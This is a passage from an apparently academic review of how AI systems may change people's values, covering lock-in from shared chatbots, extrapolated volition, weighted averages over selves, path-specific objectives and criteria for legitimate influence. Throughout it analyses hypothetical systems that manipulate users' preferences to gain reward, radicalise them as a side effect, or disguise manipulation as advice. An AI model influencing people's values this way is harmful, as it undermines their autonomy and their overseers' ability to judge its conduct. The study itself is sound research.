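Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a different process, in which many people share one AI model. The model learns from what its users believe and repeats it to them. Users treat its answers as independent evidence even though their own opinions helped form those answers, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once.

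In their mathematical version, each user repeatedly measures some unknown quantity and also consults the model. Trust is the weight that one side gives to the other's stated belief, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as its own. With *N* − 1 users, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

$$(N-1)\,\tau_{1}\,\tau_{2}>1$$

where τ<sub>1</sub> is the model's trust in each user and τ<sub>2</sub> is each user's trust in the model. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 on both sides is enough. Below the threshold, good measurements eventually win. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give a larger group less weight per member, so a large population does not cross the threshold automatically. Fact-checking also works against lock-in.

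They then used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which could see everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Opinions on whether people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals were divided at first, with an average near 0.5, and ended near 0.9. But the simulated people received no new evidence from outside, and the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how convergence could happen but not how likely it is.

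The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the ideas in users' messages, selected the 2.5 percent most closely connected with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and faster after the site switches to a model trained on newer human data.

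| Test | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Variety over time, GPT-4 users | Fell |
| Variety over time, GPT-3.5 users | Rose |
| Trend after each of three model updates | Turned downwards each time |
| Effect of updates on the same heavy users | Downwards, but just short of statistical significance |

The downward turns are the strongest result, because most other influences would change gradually rather than on the day of an update. But other measures of variety gave mixed results for one of the updates. Among heavy users, only two of six measures showed a significant effect. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the downward turns happened and call the evidence preliminary.

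The data are also weak evidence about values. Someone who asks a chatbot about fewer moral topics may care about as many as before and have found another use for the chatbot. The data don't test the DeepMind model either. In that model, people stay near their own old values, whereas Qiu and colleagues predict that people will move towards one another before they stop changing. A fall in variety supports Qiu and colleagues' prediction, but it doesn't show how far any individual lags behind a changing environment.

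### Which values are best for an environment?

For Qiu and colleagues, the group can be wrong because the quantity it estimates has a true value. Tomašev and colleagues assume something similar about values. In their model, *E* is both the direction in which conditions push people and the standard for how well they are doing.

The model does not distinguish adaptive from harmful change, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Under communism, East Germans came to favour state provision more than West Germans did. The model would score this as successful adaptation, and anyone who kept her earlier views would score worse. If a new government started to reward cruelty towards a minority, the same equations would apply, but the assistant that keeps its user 0.24 behind would have protected her. Tomašev and colleagues give the erosion of human rights as an example of harmful change, and say that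 stronger ties to past preferences might then be a safeguard.

The assumption causes more trouble when an AI system shapes the environment. A planner that paves the whole street changes which values suit the street. Residents who learn to like parking then count as well adapted, so the planner would be judged successful by a standard it had helped to set.

The finding about speed doesn't depend on this assumption. An assistant that pulls people towards their past slows any change in their values, good or bad, and researchers can't detect this by checking whether user and assistant closely agree. They could test for it by giving people who are about to become parents or move abroad an assistant with or without a memory of their earlier preferences, then measuring how fast their values change. Assistants that simply learn faster would also work without *E*. But if an assistant is to reduce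 its pull only when a user's values have fallen behind, somebody must decide what those values ought to have become.

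## Extrapolated wishes and averaged selves as fixed standards

To say that a system has changed someone's values for the worse, we need a standard that doesn't change with those values. Her current wishes can't be that standard, because the system may have shaped them, and her earliest wishes leave no room for growth. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed idealising people's wishes, averaging over their past and future selves, and giving a system no credit for anything it gains by changing people.

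### What Fred would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a man called Fred choosing between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his decision but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better, and "extrapolating" to mean working that out.

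He proposed that a very powerful AI should do this for everyone alive. It would model each person's mind and estimate what that person would want after four changes:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowing more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond |
| Thinking faster | With another week's thought, someone drops an elaborate plan for reaching a banana and chooses a simple one |
| Being more the person one wishes to be | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan |
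| Having grown up further with others | The system models how people influence one another, instead of imagining each of them alone in a padded cell |

The system would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, or "cohere". The strength and clarity of wishes would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point, which could be replaced or shut down if that were people's extrapolated wish.

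### Why the car park lessons would earn nothing

Yudkowsky wanted the system to allow for moral growth and to stop its programmers from imposing their own principles on everyone. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains more directly why the system should gain nothing by manipulating people. Suppose a pill would make you think murder is right. It would be absurd to call the pill harmless because you would approve of murder after taking it. The pill would not make murder right, just as a pill that changes how many apples you see on a table does not change how many are there.

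According to Arbital, what is right for a person is whatever extrapolation would produce from her actual mind at one particular moment. Let *E* be the process that turns a state of mind into its idealised version, and let *r<sub>t</sub>*(θ) again be the number that someone in state of mind θ would give to step *t*. The two goals then score that step differently:

$$\text{dynamic goal: } r_t(\theta_t)\qquad\qquad \text{extrapolated goal: } r_t\big(E(\theta_0)\big)$$

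A system can change θ<sub>*t*</sub>, the person's later state of mind, but not θ<sub>0</sub>, because that is already in the past. So teaching the ten residents to like car parks would gain the system nothing unless the residents, as they were before the lessons, would have approved of the result after full reflection.

The extrapolated goal also improves on freezing people's first wishes. If residents would want parking near their doors once they understood how hard walking can become, the goal includes that wish from the start. A companion entry, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, rejects the simpler idea of predicting what people will think in a thousand years, because the AI would influence what they think and, even without its influence, they might have damaged their own minds by accident.

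But a fixed standard does not rule out influence. If Derek's idealised self still wanted poetry more than happiness, the system would push him into a life he hated.

### Wishes that a system has already shaped

The extrapolated goal protects people only against influence after somebody records their state of mind. If the residents took the lessons a year before the recording, their fondness for car parks is already part of θ<sub>0</sub>.

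Extrapolation might repair some of the damage, because the idealised residents would know about the lessons and about every alternative to a car park. Many philosophers and economists draw a similar distinction between a person's actual preferences and her informed preferences, which are what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Extrapolation would work well if the lessons had relied on false claims. But if the lessons changed the standard by which residents judge a street, the residents could know every fact and still like the car park.

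*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), gives a further reason for doubt. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic facts that better information uncovers. The usual theory of rational choice, under which people should maximise the expected satisfaction of their preferences, also includes no test of which preferences are acceptable. A perfectly informed and consistent resident could therefore have preferences that somebody else had deliberately given her.

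The Arbital proposal would exclude influences that merely hack a brain, such as a spinning pattern that happens to change people's minds. The test is whether we would endorse being persuaded that way. But after the lessons, the residents would apply that test with minds the lessons had already changed. Yudkowsky accepts that extrapolation must start from the current self, and compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills.

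Slightly changing a person's wishes before they are extrapolated could greatly change the result. Suppose that, after enough reflection, residents who start out wanting less than half of the street for parking always end up wanting 0.1 of it, and those who start out wanting more than half always end up wanting 0.9. A resident who now wants 0.45 would settle on 0.1. If a system nudged her to 0.55 before anyone recorded her wishes, she would settle on 0.9, so a nudge of 0.1 would move the standard by 0.8.

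The system could also influence people later. Where nobody can predict what humanity will decide, Yudkowsky wants the system to leave the options open and wait. He also expects direct votes to take over gradually as people become wiser. But the people making those decisions will have been living with the system. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem. The system's output would strongly affect the future it was trying to extrapolate, and he wrote that he was still working out how to avoid an infinite loop.

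### More than one place to end up

Yudkowsky also accepts that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He would be content with any of them as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. This is sensible if all the endpoints are good, but it gives up the hope of a single standard for judging a system's influence.

Another essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, suggests combining all the reflective equilibria that humanity might reach and choosing what has the most coherent support among them. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's principles no longer conflict with her judgements about particular cases. Somebody must decide how much weight each equilibrium gets. If more likely equilibria get more weight, a system can strengthen the one it favours by making people more likely to reach it.

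The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a more basic worry about defining what is right as whatever reflection ends in. If reflection veered off towards "maximize bricks!" and stayed on that course, bricks would be the right answer. Arbital argues that extrapolation starts from what people already value, including life, health and happiness, and that we are not so uncertain about ethics that paperclips could be the only good. The same argument would apply to bricks, but it helps less with the residents, because people who value life, health and happiness could want either a meadow or a car park.

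### Who runs the extrapolation?

Yudkowsky says programmers should have no larger vote than anyone else, but they choose the starting procedure. He admits that their choices may make a huge difference, and that handing the decision to humanity is still a decision.

As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But people from 1800 would have found much of modern America horrifying, including things we consider moral progress. In an Arbital example, the ancient Greeks build such a system and find that it plans a future without glorious deaths in battle. Looking at the outcome would tempt them to overrule it, but if they virtuously refused to look, they might miss an error that destroyed everyone.

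It is also unclear whose wishes belong in the calculation. Arbital defends including everyone now alive, because this is a simple boundary that people could agree on before they know the result. A commenter on the page objects that people could argue just as well for all creatures, everyone who has ever lived, future generations, or weights based on present influence.

The rule for combining wishes can matter as much as the idealisation. In one proposal, people bargain over the outcome, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. A 2023 note on the Arbital page credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in this proposal. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99 percent, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to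 give the 1 percent everything in exchange for not creating the hell.

Nobody could run this procedure today. According to Arbital, it is far too difficult for a first attempt at a smarter-than-human AI, which should have a limited task instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would abandon preferences as the target, partly because it is unclear what it means to align a system with a person whose preferences change. They propose that each system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate these standards. A rule that planners must not teach residents to like whatever is cheapest would still apply after the residents' tastes had changed. But a system could try to influence the people who negotiate the rules.

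### Giving every self a vote

Extrapolation relies on one ideal judge. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) instead lets all of a person's selves take part in the decision. His book is about people choosing for themselves and opens with cases in which the choice affects what they will value.

Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She now values directing her own work slightly less than conformity, and conservation would suit her well. Police work would frustrate her with her current values, but people tend to take on the values of their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation would now.

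Relying on the later self alone does not work, because a person may regret whichever choice she makes. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she will wish she had not bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. Yudkowsky describes a similar case, which he calls "muddle", of a person who wants a banana only when he doesn't get one.

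In another case, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Whichever child she has, she will probably love that child and prefer having it to having any other. That preference would be sincere, but it is a poor reason not to wait. The eight residents who approved of their lessons were in a similar position.

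Pettigrew's answer is to combine the selves by a weighted average. If *u<sub>i</sub>* is the score that self *i* gives to an option *a*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that self's weight, the option is worth

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(a),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Averaging a person's present and future values works well when those values will change whatever anyone does. For example, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. An average gives some weight to both wishes, whereas a purely static or purely dynamic goal would ignore one.

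The average works less well when a system can create one of the voters. As an illustration, suppose a system could change a woman's values. Her past self rates this change at −10, her present self at 0, and the future self it would produce at +100. The weights are a quarter, a quarter and a half. If the system leaves her alone, every self rates the result at 0. Changing her is worth

$$\tfrac14(-10)+\tfrac14(0)+\tfrac12(100)=47.5$$

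The system therefore gains by creating the self who approves. It can offset a lower weight on that self by making her more enthusiastic. With a weight of a tenth, and the rest split equally between the other two, the change is still worth 5.5 points. The gain disappears only when the future self's weight falls to 1/21. If the system could produce a self who rated the change at 1,000, her weight would have to fall to 1/201.

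*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a similar offer. Arneson loves Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and his life will go very well. A pill would replace these attachments with others and raise his lifetime well-being. A weighted average would favor taking the pill if his new self were happy enough and were given enough weight, even though he would lose all his current attachments.

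Pettigrew could reply that the score of 100 is not meaningful until we know how to compare scores between selves, which he discusses in a chapter of its own. Suppose every self must use a scale from 0 to 1, and all three rate leaving her alone at 0.6. If they rate the change at 0.4, 0.6 and 1, it is worth 0.75, so the system still changes her. A common scale limits how much the system can gain by changing her but does not remove the incentive to do so.

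He could also exclude any self that exists only because the system created her, and count instead the future self who would have developed anyway. If that self rated the change at 0, as the present self does, the average would be −2.5 and the system would leave her alone. This works, but it relies on an inaction baseline and ignores the woman's later gratitude for a good education.

The reply that best fits the book's purpose is that the average is meant for a person's own choices. Aneri can reasonably count the satisfaction of the police officer she would become, because she knows what the training will do to her and can decide whether to accept it. A recruitment system with vacancies to fill should not make that decision for her and then count her satisfaction as its success. If so, the average alone cannot justify what a system does, because we also need to know how the new values came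 about.

### Improving one step at a time

We might not need a fixed standard if people approved of every change by the values they held at the time. Even then, the changes could run in a circle, with everyone approving each step and nobody better off at the end.

As an illustration, suppose each use of the residents' land has an underlying score that never changes: 5 for a car park, 8 for a playground and 9 for a meadow. Residents add *h* points to whatever they have now. They approve a move from *x* to *y* when

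$$u(y)>u(x)+h$$

If *h* is zero or more, every change residents approve raises the underlying score, so they can never return to where they started. Attachment to what they already have therefore prevents cycles in this example. If residents instead get bored with what they have, and *h* is −2, they count an existing meadow as 7 and replace it with a playground. They then count the playground as 6 and switch back to the meadow, repeating the cycle forever.

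Attachment does not protect the residents from a planner that chooses the order of the proposals. Suppose *h* is 2 and they start with the car park, which they count as 7. If the planner proposes the meadow first, which they count as 9, they accept it and keep it. If it proposes the playground first, they accept that too, but then count it as 10 and turn down the meadow. A planner that preferred playgrounds could therefore get one without deceiving anybody, and the residents would sincerely choose the option they valued more in every vote.

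If the planner can also change the underlying scores, the guarantee against circles no longer holds. Lessons could raise the car park's score to 12, and later lessons could lower it again. Approval at each step is therefore useful evidence only if someone other than the system controls both the order of the proposals and the lessons.

### Leaving changed values out of the score

A designer could instead let people's values change but prevent the system from gaining reward when they do. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide the world into "delicate" and "robust" parts. Delicate things, such as a user's preferences, are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. Everything else is robust, meaning that designers can let the system pursue it in the ordinary way.

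Farquhar and colleagues represent this with a causal diagram. Arrows run from the system's action to the robust state *S* and the delicate state *Z*, and from both to the reward. *S* and *Z* also influence each other over time. The system has an incentive to control *Z* only if a path leads from its action through *Z* to the reward.

The remedy is to remove the arrows into *Z* from the system's actions and from *S* when calculating the score. The real world doesn't change, and the system may still influence people. But the score treats their values as if they had developed under some default action *ā*, such as doing nothing. In simplified notation, an action *a* has these two scores:

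$$\text{ordinary: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(S_a,\,Z_a)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(S_{a,Z_{\bar a}},\,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

Here *Z<sub>ā</sub>* is how values would have developed under the default, and *S<sub>a,Z<sub>ā</sub></sub>* is how the rest of the world would develop if the system took action *a* while values followed that default course. The ten residents would have kept wanting a meadow, so the six-month totals are the same as under the static goal: 40 for building the meadow and 10 for the lessons.

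The path-specific score also handles a case where the static goal fails. A static goal rewards Charlie's assistant for frightening him into drinking two units of water a day. The path-specific score is based on how much he would have drunk if he had never been frightened, which is only one unit, so the assistant gains nothing by frightening him.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent fetching ice cream. The long way earns 1 point, because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person were still there, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

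That flexibility has a drawback for values, because this version of the method uses the current state as the reference point for each new decision. If a feed accidentally makes its users a little more fearful each day, each day's level of fear becomes the new starting point. The method gives the feed no incentive to make them more fearful, but also none to restore their earlier state.

A system also gets no credit for useful influence. The trainer that nudges Diana to exercise could not count her later enthusiasm in its favour, and a tutor could not count a pupil's new love of music.

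### Influence that nobody rewards

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. During training, the best learners still replaced the worst, but the test now scored them on the clicks they would have got if readers' interests had developed without their influence. In 100 runs, three versions of the method slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy.

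The drift continued, though. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because readers in this simulation always grow fonder of what they are shown. An accurate system shows them the same topics more often, so it changes them faster even when it gains nothing from the change. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, rotating the learners, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the learners more accurate.

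Removing the incentive therefore makes people safe only if their values are also "stable", meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare stable values to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many sides. The evidence from X is mixed, since its algorithm changed some users' opinions but not their partisanship.

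Farquhar and colleagues also describe how stability could fail. The posts that most interest a user might also be the ones that radicalise him. A system that optimised only for his interest would then radicalise him as a side effect, and the path-specific score would not discourage this.

The score is also hard to calculate. Designers cannot measure it over more than one step by experiment alone, because nobody can observe a world in which the system has acted but people's values have developed as if it had not. They need a simulation or strong assumptions, and a poor model of users would give misleading scores.

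Designers must also decide which things are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. On the news site, they treated readers' interests as delicate but loyalty as a fair reward for good service, so their method barely affected the changes in loyalty. A designer who worried about addiction might have classed loyalty as delicate too.

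## The fox, the grapes and the jazz lovers: judging how a value was formed

Extrapolation, weighted averages and path-specific scores all judge a person's new values using another set of values. Another approach is to examine how she came to hold the new ones. Someone might come to like car parks because walking has become painful, or because a planner gave her lessons. We might accept the change in one case and reject it in the other without deciding whether car parks are good.

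We can call a change of values legitimate if the person has no good reason to reject the process that produced it. The main difficulty is deciding which reasons are good. A system that shapes people's values may also shape their opinion of that process.

### Grapes out of reach

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox as his main example of an adaptive preference, a want that has shrunk or shifted to match what is available. He contrasts this with "character planning", which means deliberately changing what one wants. A Stoic who trains himself not to crave wealth ends up as content as the fox, but he chose the change and could explain it. The fox's desire changed without his noticing, because wanting the grapes was frustrating.

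Elster also connects the problem to freedom. If a fox could easily have the grapes and still doesn't want them, it can't be rejecting them because they are out of reach. This suggests a practical check of putting the grapes within reach and seeing whether the fox wants them again. The check can miss some cases, though, because a want can outlast the conditions that produced it. After 1990, many East Germans moved towards western answers about the state, but the movement then slowed sharply.

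A system that controls what is available can create adaptive preferences without persuading anyone. Suppose the planner fences off the land where a meadow could go and never mentions it again. After ten years, few residents think about meadows and most are satisfied with their street. An investigator who searched the planner's messages for propaganda would find none.

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known case against trusting this sort of contentment. People who have been poor or subordinate all their lives may learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. If we measured welfare by satisfaction, the people most resigned to deprivation might seem to be doing well. Sen preferred to look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat enough, read, and move about freely. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, cites feminist and critical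 race scholarship with a similar view, that unequal power shapes what people want from work and care, how much risk they accept, and whether they stand up for themselves.

Donald Bruckner replied in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that we shouldn't dismiss a preference just because limited options helped cause it. Almost everybody gives up some ambitions and comes to care about things within reach. If a runner injures her knee, takes up swimming and grows to love it, it would be silly to tell her that she doesn't really want to swim. Bruckner's test is whether a person would endorse the preference on reflection.

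He is right about the runner, and probably about many of Sen's contented poor, who may have good reason to pursue what they now care about. But whether people have reason to act on their preferences is a separate question from whether a system deserves credit for satisfying them. Nobody's score improves when the injured runner learns to love swimming, whereas the planner's score rises when the residents forget about the meadow. The residents can therefore have every reason to enjoy the street they now like even if the planner has no claim to have served them well.

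### Two people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann's essays *The Value Change Problem* develop a test of the process by which a value changes. In her main example, Daniel is bored by jazz and once fell asleep at a concert, but he suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and he comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Both end up with the same value, so anything wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she came to hold it.

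Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns how institutions work, not whether each of their decisions is good. Ammann judges a value change by how far the person herself determines it and whether she can still "course-correct", meaning slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any point. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meeting with the cult, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose.

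Finley's case falls between them. A recommender feed shows Finley video after video about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is reading books about it and going to concerts. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no earlier inkling that jazz might be worth the effort, and the company chose the videos with its income in mind. Ammann leaves the case open because she thinks legitimacy may come in degrees.

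Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, are more worried about people like Finley. They argue that when a person's values change without her noticing, the change can alienate her from her identity, even if nobody manipulated her. Aboodi replies that such changes are a problem only when manipulation causes them, and that the concern with authenticity is peculiar to western, educated, rich societies. The example of the rice farmers in Ningxia gives this reply some support. They probably absorbed much of their outlook without noticing, and it seems odd to call a whole village inauthentic. If every unnoticed change were illegitimate, very few of anyone's values would be legitimate.

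Ammann argues that AI systems should "neither cause value change illegitimately, nor forestall legitimate cases". *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the 2023 workshop version of her argument, makes the same two demands. The assistant that kept reminding a woman of her old career goals could violate the second without persuading her of anything.

Ammann, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes one way this could happen. When an institution replaces a rich value with a simple measure, people focus on what the measure captures and stop noticing the rest. Grades, for example, can crowd out curiosity. If a firm gives its current criteria for screening job applicants to an AI system, the system will apply them more consistently than a person would. But a person reading the applications might discover that the firm had been looking for the wrong thing.

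One reader of the essays objected that only our means should ever change and that we should want to keep our final values forever, but admitted that people don't distinguish well between the two. Someone who can't tell which of her values are final has a reason to keep the freedom to revise all of them. Ammann uses a similar argument from John Stuart Mill, that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what matters.

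### Pills, parents and teachers

Readers of Ammann's essays tested her criterion on medication. Heroin changes what a person wants by acting directly on her brain. Antidepressants also act on the brain, but few people think that a patient who recovers her interest in life has been wronged, so physical intrusion alone doesn't seem to make a change illegitimate. Perhaps what matters is that she took the drug voluntarily, but we would still have to explain the case of a patient who willingly takes the same pill and, through a rare reaction, develops schizophrenia, which she did not choose.

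Requiring people to understand and approve of the change in advance might help. One reader answered with the case of a peaceful man who is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one percentage point more like a murderer. He understands the offer and accepts. The pill also makes him slightly more willing to take another, and after a hundred pills he is a murderer. At every step he was informed, consented and was free to stop, but the pills took away his wish to stop. He could sign a contract at the start that forbade further pills, but then his later self would be bound by a promise he no longer agreed with, as Alice was when she wanted fast food.

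The murder pill exposes a gap in the requirement of course-correction. A person can keep the ability to turn back but lose any reason to use it, and checking only for the ability would not detect that loss.

An opposite objection is that some good changes can't be stopped halfway, just as it can be dangerous to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. If a person approves of such a change now, and her fully informed later self would too, it seems acceptable even though she can't course-correct. Ammann is drawn to this argument but doubts that there is a single later self to consult, or that anyone could know what she would say. She accepts that her criterion will forbid some changes that would have been good, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button.

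The criterion is harder to apply to upbringing. A three-year-old doesn't determine her own moral education and can't leave it. Carlsmith describes a young child as something between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. Parents deciding whether to teach her to share can't find out what she would want on reflection, because there may not yet be any fact about it. So a strict reading of the criterion would condemn all parents, including those who teach no values themselves and leave that to other people.

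A looser reading would judge an upbringing by what it enables the child to do later. A school that teaches its pupils to question their teachers gives them a means of course-correction they lacked at the start. Ammann calls her account a starting point and wanted to test it on parenting and education. Many institutions also deliberately change what adults want. Kanwal and Tran mention public health campaigns against smoking, which treat the wish to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation.

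Sharma and colleagues, who graded real conversations with Claude, had to turn these distinctions into written instructions. They told their grader not to record a distorted value judgement if a user had reflected on the AI's view, worked it into her own thinking, and felt that the result authentically represented her values, even if her opinion had changed completely. That is a sensible description of learning, but a user who had learnt nothing could describe herself the same way, just as the man with the pills might feel that he had become more himself.

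Consent doesn't guarantee a good result either. People buy step counters because they know the numbers will motivate them, and the counters often work. Nguyen worries that buyers then come to care about the daily total, which is much narrower than health. A buyer can end up walking in circles at midnight to reach her target, even though she chose the device, understood it, and can take it off whenever she likes.

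### Five conditions on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions for legitimately changing people, rather than a single test. Within those conditions, they say, a system should try to improve people's well-being, as best it can estimate it. The conditions assume that preferences have layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to values. We can illustrate each condition by applying it to the lessons that taught eight residents to like their car park.

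| Condition | What it requires | Would the lessons pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | A person's wants, goals, identity and values should not stay in conflict | Yes, if they change the residents' values as well as their wants |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she should not wish that things had gone some other available way | Yes, all eight approve |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences should stay within set limits of how they would have developed under a baseline | No, if the limits are tight |
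| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that feed her preferences should not grow | Yes, if the lessons contain only true claims |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain her preferences are, the more the system should keep her options open | Yes, once the system is confident that she likes car parks |

A thorough programme of lessons can pass four of the five tests. It may even make a resident's values more coherent. A resident who parks outside her door every day but dreams of a meadow is in conflict with herself, and one way to end the conflict is to remove the dream. The fox also becomes more coherent when he gives up on the grapes. He fails on epistemic integrity if he wrongly believes that they are sour, but he passes if he merely stops caring about them.

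The lessons pass the test of reflective endorsement because Kanwal and Tran judge the whole history by the person's preferences at the end. This matches final reward among the eight goals for Bob, and the converted Bob would approve of every video. They say other versions are possible, such as requiring endorsement throughout a period.

That leaves bounded influence to provide most of the protection. Write *θ<sub>t</sub>* for a person's preferences at step *t*, π for the system's policy, π<sub>0</sub> for the baseline policy, and *d* for some measure of distance. The condition is

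$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t$$

Δ(*t*) is how far the system has moved her, on average, from where she would otherwise be at step *t*. *B* limits the total over the whole period, and δ<sub>max</sub> limits each step.

Suppose residents would want half their street for parking if a planner left them alone. We follow them for twelve months with a budget of 2 and a monthly limit of 0.4.

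| What the planner does | Total over the year | Largest monthly distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign moves everyone by 0.5 for one month, then wears off | 0.5 | 0.5 | Breaks the monthly limit |
| Everyone moves by 0.3 in the first month and stays there | 3.6 | 0.3 | Exceeds the budget |
| Everyone moves by another 0.02 each month | 1.56 | 0.24 | Allowed |
| Each resident has an even chance of moving up or down by 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Allowed |

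The budget counts a lasting change again every month, so a small permanent shift can use up more of it than a large brief one. The monthly limit stops the brief campaign.

Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each step as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures the distance from the baseline at each step. A system could therefore cover the whole permitted distance in a single month. The planner in the second row covers three-quarters of it in the first month, and only the budget stops it from going further. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each month's distance with the previous month's.

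The slow drift in the third row is allowed for a year. If the designers then start a new budget from the residents' current wishes, the drift is allowed for a second year, and by the end the residents want 98 percent of the street for parking. In the last row, the planner has split the town into people who want nearly the whole street for parking and people who want almost none of it, but the formula detects no change because it compares averages. Comparing the whole spread of outcomes would fix this, but it would require much better predictions.

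### What somebody would have to measure

To apply these conditions, a designer needs to know a person's preferences in every layer, the beliefs behind them, and how both would have developed under the baseline. She can't observe any of these directly, so the system has to infer them from what people do and say, and asking can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. The designer must also choose the distance measure, the budget, the limit on each step, and how much inner conflict and regret to tolerate.

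The choice of baseline alone can decide the result. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would be 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 if nobody taught her, and 0.6 with a good human tutor. An AI tutor raises it to 0.7. If the limit on change is 0.4, the AI breaks it when compared with no teaching (a change of 0.5) but not when compared with the human tutor (a change of 0.1). Kanwal and Tran recommend the human tutor as the comparison in education, and that seems right for this pupil. But a company could use the same reasoning to compare its feed with a competitor's more addictive one.

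They also concede that a baseline of no intervention fails where people's lives are already going badly because of discrimination, addiction or violence. Without intervention, Sen's contented poor would go on wanting little, and a tight limit on influence would preserve that. Loosening the limit for them requires someone to judge that their present wants are defective, which is the sort of judgement the limit was meant to avoid.

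Kanwal and Tran present the five conditions as one reasonable set and leave many details open. The suggestion that the requirements should grow with a system's influence doesn't depend on those details. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the same point about welfare. The more power a system has over people's preferences, the less its sales or engagement show about their well-being, and the more it needs endorsement, disclosure, ways to contest and reverse changes to those preferences, and independent measures of how people are doing.

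### Can anyone define manipulation?

Ammann's criterion depends on distinguishing self-determined change from manipulation. In 2026, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued, as his current guess, that people's ordinary idea of manipulation may be too confused to build into a very capable system.

Suppose one man tells another that a button rings a bell, when it actually opens a safe. The second man presses it, and we say the first man opened the safe. According to Byrnes, we reach this verdict by tracing the causes back until we arrive at somebody's free will and stopping there, as if nothing had caused that person to want what he wanted. But hunger, hormones, friends and upbringing all cause people to want things. The better a system could predict how people's desires respond to their surroundings, the less sense it would make of a rule that assumes those desires begin with the people themselves.

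People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes points out that the famous book on winning friends has "influence people" in its title, not "manipulate people". A system with a strong goal and a rule against manipulation might therefore shift people's norms gradually towards its goal and class every step as helpful advice.

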